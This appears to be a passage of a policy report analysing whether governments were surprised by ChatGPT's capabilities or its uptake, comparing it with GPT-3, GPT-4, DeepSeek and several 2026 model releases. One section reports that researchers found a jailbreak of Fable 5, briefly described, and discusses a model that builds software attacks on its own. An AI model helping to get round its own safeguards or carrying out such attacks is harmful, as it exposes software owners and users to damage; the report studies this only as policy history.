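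Pew did not ask people to weigh AI against inflation or immigration, so its question measures how they feel about AI, not how much priority they give it. Parliamentary debates are a closer measure of what this report calls salience. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) searched the legislative proceedings of 80 countries for "artificial intelligence" and found 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Britain had the most in 2023, with 405.

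Legislators had been mentioning AI more often for years, so some of that increase would have happened without ChatGPT. Stanford HAI reports that mentions grew almost tenfold from 2016 to 2023, which implies growth of about a third a year up to 2022. At that rate there would have been some 1,650 mentions in 2023, about 500 fewer than there were. The calculation assumes steady growth, which is generous, but it suggests that the increase accelerated in 2023.

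Legislators discussed AI much more than they passed laws about it. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, and passed one. Over the same period, the number of new laws mentioning AI across 128 countries fell from 39 to 28, and only two of the 28 were mainly about AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts mentions of AI by a different method, counting each legislative session only once, so its figures can't be combined with the earlier series. They show attention still growing, from 1,557 mentions in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025.

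The third measure has the best-timed reading from before the release. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, asks experts from government, business, universities and civil society to judge the severity of a list of global risks. More than 1,200 of them answered for *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) between 7 September and 5 October 2022, ending eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The survey grouped AI with biotechnology and quantum computing under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". In the Forum's full list, the experts ranked this risk last of 32 over the next two years. It was also outside the top ten over ten years.

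In the previous edition, a similar risk, "adverse tech advances", had ranked eighth in the ten-year outlook, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The experts' concern about new technology had therefore fallen in the year that DeepMind published Chinchilla and OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to the public. Changes to the list explain little of the fall, because the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Perception Survey 2022-2023* (2023) split the failure of climate action into two risks, which took one extra place in the top ten.

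After the release, the World Economic Forum gave AI its own entry in its risk rankings. AI came sixth over ten years in the 2024 and 2025 editions and fifth in 2026, but it has stayed near the bottom over two years, at 30th in the *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026). The experts evidently came to see AI as a serious long-term danger. It first entered the top ten risks for the current year in 2026, in eighth place, and only 4 per cent of respondents chose it as the most pressing. Some of their worry about AI may also be reflected in the ranking for misinformation, which came second over two years.

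These experts are not ministers, and the change of category makes the comparison less exact than Pew's. Still, their autumn 2022 ranking is good evidence of what well-connected people expected, because they gave it before they knew what would happen.

### What governments did and the reasons they gave

Some AI policies of 2023 were not reactions to ChatGPT, despite their timing. Stanford HAI's timeline for the year opens with China's deep synthesis rules, which officials had signed five days before ChatGPT's release. It also includes an American bill to let the Defense Department buy AI tools to protect its networks. In January the US standards agency, NIST, published an AI risk management framework that Congress had ordered two years earlier. The steps below were more plausibly responses to the new systems.

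| Date in 2023 | Who acted | Step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | UK | Announced a taskforce on foundation models | Capability: Britain needed its own expertise in powerful models |
| 29 March | UK | Education department's statement on generative AI | Use: by pupils and teachers |
| 31 March | Italy | Data-protection authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data | Use: privacy, and no check on children's ages |
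| 4 May | US | Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies | Use: products should be safe before the public gets them |
| 20 May | G7 | Leaders began the "Hiroshima process" on generative AI | Use: its growing prominence across countries and sectors |
| 7 June | UK | Announced a summit on AI safety | Capability: risks from the most advanced systems |
| 21 July | US | Seven companies made voluntary commitments | Both: security tests for new models, and labels to earn public trust |
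| 30 October | US | President Biden's executive order | Capability: the speed of its advance |
| 30 October | G7 | Code of conduct for developers | Capability: recent advances in the most powerful systems |
| 1 and 2 November | UK | Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute | Capability: abilities that are hard to predict |

Most of these texts mention several reasons, so classifying them takes some judgement, but the order is clear enough. In the spring, governments' reasons mostly concerned a product that people were already using. Italy's regulator acted after a fault exposed some users' conversations and payment details, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes. From June, governments mostly wrote about what future models might be able to do.

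By the end of May 2023, governments had more to react to than ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and more than a thousand researchers and executives had called for a six-month pause in training stronger models. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers had first worried about personal data and pupils using ChatGPT to write essays, but now they were hearing warnings of catastrophe from the developers.

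No government gave public concern as its main reason for any of these steps. That is weak evidence that public concern played no part, because politicians rarely say in official documents that they are acting because voters are worried. The G7 leaders came closest to citing it when they described generative AI as "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors".

Government activity on AI also moved faster than the institutions meant to support it. The British government announced in September that it had a central function to monitor AI risks. On 28 November Baroness Harding, a member of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said that as far as the committee could discover, the function did not exist yet. She asked Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whether that was right, and McLean did not know.

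### ChatGPT as a focusing event

Political scientists call an event that pushes a neglected problem up the agenda a "focusing event". The term is associated with John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US government. Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997) as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time.

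Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events matter most when organised groups are ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is the standard example. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after the spill. Specialists learned little about the danger from the spill, but it made the stalemate hard to defend.

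ChatGPT best fits the last part of the definition. In July 2022 a few British officials knew what GPT-3 could do, and they could put it in a footnote because hardly anybody was asking about it. In December ministers' children could try ChatGPT as soon as ministers' advisers could, so officials lost any control they had over when the subject would come up. Organised campaigners were also ready, having pressed the EU on general-purpose AI for more than a year.

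ChatGPT's release fits the condition about harm less well. Teachers came closest to being an injured community, and most of the harm that politicians talked about lay in the future. Birkland's definition allows for future harm, but such harm is easier to dispute than the damage from an oil spill, and people disagreed about what ChatGPT had revealed.

Attention also grew too slowly to be a response to a single event. Congress held hearings on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill within weeks, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman first testified to the Senate in May 2023, five and a half months after ChatGPT's release. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what solving it would cost, and gradually loses interest. Pew's figures show no such decline up to 2026, and mentions in legislatures grew by a fifth in 2024.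 The release looks more like the first in a series of focusing events, each of which renewed attention before it faded, so it is difficult to attribute what governments did in the autumn of 2023 to ChatGPT alone.

### What officials said had surprised them

The British government made the most direct statement in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It wrote that the abilities of the most advanced models "have appeared faster than we expected". It added that the pace had surprised forecasters and machine-learning experts, which is true of those who took part in forecasting contests before ChatGPT.

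It is less clear who "we" were. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent government policy, and the department that named GPT-3 and Chinchilla in 2022 had evidently been following the research. Developers had also published results before November 2022 on most of the abilities that the UK government listed, including fluent writing, working computer code, plausible news articles, translation and summaries of long documents. Even its example of a model explaining jokes it had never seen came from PaLM, a Google system announced in April 2022. GPT-4's calculus score, which was around that of the median human test-taker, was new. The government's surprise may have been real, but much of it concerned abilities that officials could have read about earlier.

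McLean told the Lords that the paper was "a sort of call to arms", in contrast to an appendix by her own staff at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which she called "a piece of honest brokerage". The government said the paper was meant to explain why more research into AI risk was needed, and rapid, unexpected progress is a good argument for such research.

In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), prepared for the summit, GO-Science presented 2022 as the year AI "break[s] into the public consciousness". It attributed this to access, because the tools were "suddenly available to millions", who could use them in simple language and without code. GO-Science described a change in uptake and public attention, but did not say that it had not expected it.

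GO-Science scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on several scales, with separate scores for capability and use. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", capability scores 5 and use only 2, while in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both score 5. Officials were thus planning in late 2023 both for very capable systems that caught on and for ones that did not. McLean told the Lords that some permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, had tried the scenarios for the first time the previous Friday.

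Baroness Fraser also asked McLean whether Britain had warning indicators for the risks of AI, as it does for pandemics. McLean answered that it could not yet have them for the catastrophic risks, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between the present and a catastrophe. By contrast, she could have described in detail how a case of swine flu becomes a pandemic. Her answer concerns future dangers, not what officials had expected in 2022, so it is not an admission of surprise, though it does mean that the government might be surprised again. She came closest to discussing the past when she spoke of a "step change in apparent capability", and the word "apparent" leaves room for the view that the abilities existed before most people noticed them.

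European politicians also talked mainly about the technology. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote in an open letter that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had anticipated. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Parliament that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated". In the same passage she called it powerful and accessible, so she may also have had its spread in mind.

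In the United States, Biden's executive order of October 2023 cited "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing", which is a reason for urgency but not quite an admission of surprise. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog, some bad machine-written poetry and a demonstration of voice cloning. Biden's reaction is weak evidence of what his science advisers knew.

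### How far to trust these accounts

People usually misremember in the other direction. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Asked later to recall their estimates, many students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events that had happened. This suggests that officials in 2023 would have been inclined to claim they had foreseen ChatGPT.

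People who might be blamed behave differently. Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor (1991) studied a round of layoffs and found that workers who had lost their jobs thought the layoffs less foreseeable than did colleagues who had kept theirs. A worker who could have seen the layoffs coming could have done something about them. Similarly, a minister asked why there was no plan for chatbots in schools will find it more comfortable to say that nobody expected them than to say that the department read about them and did nothing. Von der Leyen's remark also protects the Commission, since nobody can blame it for missing what the developers missed.

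We should expect officials to report surprise at ChatGPT's capabilities more often than surprise at its uptake, even if they experienced both equally. Officials who said they knew about the models but did not imagine pupils using them would be admitting a failure to understand schools, which governments are supposed to understand. Unexpectedly fast technical progress is easier to admit to missing, because it happened in a specialised field where even experts were wrong.

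The statements are still useful evidence. The claim that forecasters underestimated progress is supported by dated forecasts, and a minister who had read nothing about language models could sincerely be amazed by one. But the statements deserve most weight when they went against the speaker's interest. Two of those concerned uptake, though of social media rather than AI. At Altman's hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better on AI. When a member of the Lords committee raised the difficulty of regulating social media, McLean replied, "I regret the things that we did not do already, don't you think?"

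## The two claims tested by premise and against other AI releases

Officials had reasons to blame their surprise on the technology, so their own accounts are not enough to establish whether the capability claim or the uptake claim is correct. A better test is to check each claim's premises against dated evidence.

### The premises of the capability claim

The capability claim needs three premises.

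1. At the end of 2022, AI systems could do more than the public evidence had implied.
2. Official documents had not recorded these abilities.
3. Governments that changed course in 2023 did so because of the abilities.

The forecasting contests best support the idea that AI had advanced faster than the evidence suggested. Paid forecasters gave low odds to test scores that models soon reached, and researchers who trusted the scaling laws still could not predict which abilities a larger model would have.

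But ChatGPT was not ahead of published research when it came out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-3.5 at 70.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and two Google models at 70.7 and 75.2 per cent. Google had published both in October 2022. GPT-3.5 was well ahead of other general language models at writing code, but GitHub had been selling a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model since June 2022.

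Exam scores do not measure how well ChatGPT handled beginners' questions, so they do not rule out the narrower premise that it was easier to use than the evidence implied. The premise is also stronger for officials who had stopped following the evidence early. The drafters of Britain's AI strategy finished in September 2021, and GPT-3.5 was a large advance on the models public then.

The foresight reports from Washington and Brussels did not describe ChatGPT's abilities, but the Council of the EU, a British ministry and the Chinese internet regulator had all written about programs that generate text or answer questions. Mentioning such programs in a footnote does not inform a cabinet, but that is a failure of communication rather than a lack of foresight.

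Newspapers of the time are little help in establishing what governments were reacting to in 2023, because journalists did not separate the two surprises. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) examines articles on education from *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist*, and quotes a passage that puts 100 million users and "unprecedented capabilities" in the same sentence. Governments' stated reasons are more useful. In the spring they mostly concerned use, and from June they mostly concerned the abilities of future models. The later measures are hard to explain by user numbers, which supports the claim that capabilities were the surprise. But a much better model than ChatGPT's original one was out by then, and a government could react to it without having been surprised by ChatGPT's capabilities.

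### The premises of the uptake claim

The uptake claim needs four premises.

1. The abilities were already public before ChatGPT's release.
2. Some official bodies had recorded them.
3. No official body expected mass use within months.
4. Policy moved only after mass use.

The model can be called public even though only approved developers could use it until November 2021, because a government could have asked for access. The Georgetown researchers got access while ordinary customers were still waiting for approval.

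The objection that following plain instructions is itself an ability is harder to answer, though OpenAI's later tests help the uptake claim a little. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions with and without training on human feedback, which fits the view that this training mainly makes existing abilities easier to use. But a multiple-choice exam is a very poor way to measure improvement in conversation.

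Official records of the abilities existed. This premise is easy to satisfy, since someone looking back can find a mention of almost anything, but it is somewhat stronger here because the records came from offices whose job was to act. The British department that named GPT-3 was in charge of AI regulation, and the Council of the EU was drafting the law that would apply to general-purpose AI.

No document examined here contains an official forecast of mass use within months. That absence alone is weak evidence that governments did not expect it, but the British strategy and the EU drafts also assumed that AI would spread through organisations. The Chinese regulator did consider the general public but gave no estimate of numbers. A single memo from Singapore or Seoul could refute the premise that no government made such a forecast. Even if the premise is true, it may not show that governments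 were unusually badly informed, since OpenAI's own staff did not expect mass use either.

Read literally, the premise that policy moved only after mass use is false. China signed its deep synthesis rules before ChatGPT opened, and the EU had already been debating general-purpose AI for a year. It is closer to the truth that governments addressed the public's use of chatbots only after the rush, but even this needs correcting because nobody had measured the rush properly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), a study of Italy's ban, warns that there was no reliable data on ChatGPT's spread through the economy and that media hype might mislead people about its adoption by companies. Ministers were responding to reports of mass use, and so more to ChatGPT's prominence than to its adoption.

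A more serious problem is that most of the policy came after GPT-4 as well as after the rush.

### GPT-4 as a second surprise

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and compared the new model with GPT-3.5 on exams written for people and on standard benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam, out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 | 87 |
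| MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, a test of writing short programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Essay section of the GRE, a graduate admission test, out of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| High-school Advanced Placement exam in English literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4's most famous result was its bar exam score, which OpenAI put at around the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with the 10th for GPT-3.5. That ranking was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that a reanalysis by Martinez put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. Martinez disputed the comparison group, so the improvement over GPT-3.5 is still large.

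Some of this improvement was foreseeable. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that the right answer was among GPT-3.5's top two choices 71 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice part, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and predicted that a language model would pass that part "in the near future". Hypermind's paid forecasters did much worse, as GPT-4 scored nearly fourteen points above their median forecast for the best MMLU score by June 2023.

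OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's capabilities better than outsiders could. It predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the HumanEval problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Outsiders could not have made the same prediction, because OpenAI kept the model's size, training data and computing power secret. GPT-4 had also finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and hardly anyone outside the company and its partners knew. GPT-4's capabilities therefore did surprise governments, which raises the question of how much of the policy of 2023 was a response to GPT-4.

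Several measures came too early to be responses to GPT-4's release on 14 March. Britain announced its taskforce on foundation models the day before, and *Politico*'s report on ChatGPT and the AI Act appeared on 3 March. In February, Italy's data-protection authority stopped the companion chatbot Replika from processing Italians' data, citing risks to children, and its order against ChatGPT eight weeks later raised similar concerns. These dates don't fully rule out GPT-4's influence, because Microsoft had put the model in its Bing search engine in February without saying so, and journalists had published some alarming conversations with it.

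Who had access to GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI offered it to people who paid $20 a month and to developers on a waiting list, while everyone else went on using GPT-3.5, so pupils with free accounts were handing in essays written by the older model. Exam results suggest that GPT-4 would not have changed the schools' problem much anyway, since it scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on the essay section of the GRE or in English literature. Those scales are coarse and may hide some progress. When OpenAI had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from real users, they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 per cent of them, a clear but less dramatic gap than the one on the bar exam.

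So GPT-4 explains little of what governments did about privacy and schools that spring, but much more of what came afterwards. The open letters are the main link between GPT-4 and those later events.

### The letters of March and May 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. Its reasons were that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", for which it cited two papers on GPT-4, and that companies were racing to build minds that nobody could understand or control. It gave no user numbers.

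Some of the institute's worries depend on wide use. A flood of propaganda requires many people producing it, or a few producing a lot, and machines cannot take over all the jobs unless employers buy them. But the institute based its limit on the model's power and did not mention how many people had access.

The statement on extinction risk, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, came out in May. It was a single sentence and gave no reasons. According to a short introduction, journalists, policymakers and the public were increasingly discussing the risks of AI, but people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organisers evidently thought the public was ready to listen. Britain announced its AI safety summit eight days after the statement.

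The letters support the capability claim for the second half of 2023, since they were about what GPT-4 and its successors could do. However, the Future of Life Institute had been pressing the EU about GPT-3 since August 2021, with some success among officials but very little attention from anyone else. GPT-4 strengthened its argument, and it now had an audience because tens of millions of people had just tried a chatbot. Other AI releases offer some evidence of what capability or uptake would have done alone.

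### Seven releases compared

| Release | New capability | Mass use | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Large | No; approved developers only | Almost none at the time |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Modest | Tens of millions of people in two months | Privacy orders, school guidance and redrafted EU rules |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Large | Mainly paying customers | Hard to separate from the response to ChatGPT |
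| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Close to the best American models, but cheaper and free to download | Top of the US app chart within a week | Privacy orders and bans on official devices within weeks |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Large, in hacking | No; about 50 organisations at first | Executive order in June |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Mythos's abilities behind safeguards | Open to the public for three days | Export controls, relaxed on 30 June |
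| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Moderate, in hacking | No; selected partners | Limited release at the government's request until July |

GPT-3 was a larger advance over its predecessors than ChatGPT was, but ChatGPT had many more users. Governments almost entirely ignored GPT-3 when it appeared, which is what we would expect if ChatGPT surprised them by its uptake.

### DeepSeek

The success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025 consisted of three events that together looked like a single shock. The models came first, and anyone could download them. On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, with a paper that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far below what people assumed American companies were spending. On 20 January it published R1, which works through a problem at length before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and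 code.

By 27 January, DeepSeek's free chatbot had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. That day, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17 per cent, wiping nearly $600 billion off the company's value. Investors feared that companies would need fewer chips, though the cost figure behind this fear had been public for a month. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day.

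Governments then acted quickly, mostly against the app. Italy's data-protection authority blocked it on 30 January. Taiwan and Australia barred it from official devices within about a week, and South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February. They were worried about where a Chinese company would send users' data, and would have had little reason to worry about this if only researchers had run the model on their own computers.

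That fits the uptake claim well, with two reservations. R1 came out only a week before the rush, so nobody can say how much attention it would have attracted without the app. Washington also had a kind of capability surprise. American officials had restricted China's access to advanced chips partly to keep its AI behind, and after R1 they had to reconsider who could build such a model.

### The American interventions of 2026

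In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it first to 12 partner companies in technology and finance, which could use it to repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model caused panic among foreign governments and businesses, which clamoured for access. Almost nobody had used Mythos, so the political attention it received cannot have come from uptake.

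On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order sets no threshold for the number of users and disclaims mandatory licensing.

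A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the general public. Government action took it offline within four days. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions, and Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy described it to the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. When it did not, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everybody.

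The government acted on a disputed demonstration of what the model could do once someone had got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and says other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's findings, largely agreed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), however, quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". If Anthropic was right, the government was alarmed by an ability that was already public, much as ministers were in 2022.

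There is less evidence of mass use in this case. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that describes how many people could use it. The number who did so in three days is unknown, and no official gave user numbers as a reason. The release was not a surprise either. Anthropic had told the government about it several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited by Axios. The government had also helped to test the safeguards.

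Politics may explain part of the reaction. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denied any link to the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company restored access at the start of July, after the Commerce Department relaxed the controls.

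OpenAI's experience is a useful check because the company was on much better terms with the White House. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for this, and that OpenAI does not want the practice to become the norm. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the request came from the White House's cyber and science offices, and that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile users got the model.

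In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rivalled an early version of Mythos on one hacking benchmark while writing about a third as much text, but it did not complete an attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself. The government cleared it for wide release on 8 July. Hostility to Anthropic therefore cannot fully explain the June interventions, though it may explain why Anthropic got an ultimatum and OpenAI got a request.

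On hacking, then, the American government now reacts before mass use. It acted on Mythos when a few dozen organisations had it, and on GPT-5.6 before any ordinary customer did. It handled Fable in a less orderly way, objecting only after the launch though it had had weeks to do so. It is hard to tell how the system works now. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models were covered.

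These cases do not refute the uptake claim about 2022, because the abilities are of different kinds. One machine-written essay does little harm, and schools had a problem only because so many pupils could produce them, whereas a single criminal with a good enough hacking tool can do serious damage. An official who knew what GPT-3 could do may have been sensible not to be alarmed so long as few people could use it, but it would have been reckless to take the same attitude to Mythos.

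### Limits of the comparison

Seven releases are too few to measure how much capability and use each contributed, and they are not a fair sample because all of them eventually became famous. Adding Chinchilla and other strong models that only specialists noticed would strengthen the case for uptake. Other cases would weaken it. In March 2025 a new image generator in ChatGPT brought OpenAI a million new users in one hour, by Altman's account, and governments did little about it. Heavy use of a product may prompt governments to act only while the product is unfamiliar.

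The cases are also not independent. American officials in 2026 had lived through ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and had laboratories reporting to them on dangerous abilities. If Mythos had been released in 2020, governments might have been as indifferent to it as they were to GPT-3, which had the added disadvantage of appearing in the first months of a pandemic. The cases also involve different governments, and those from 2026 all involve one administration that had a quarrel with one of the two companies.

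There is also no comparison that would settle the question about GPT-4. That would require a 2023 in which OpenAI had sold GPT-4 to developers, as it had GPT-3, but had never opened ChatGPT to the public.
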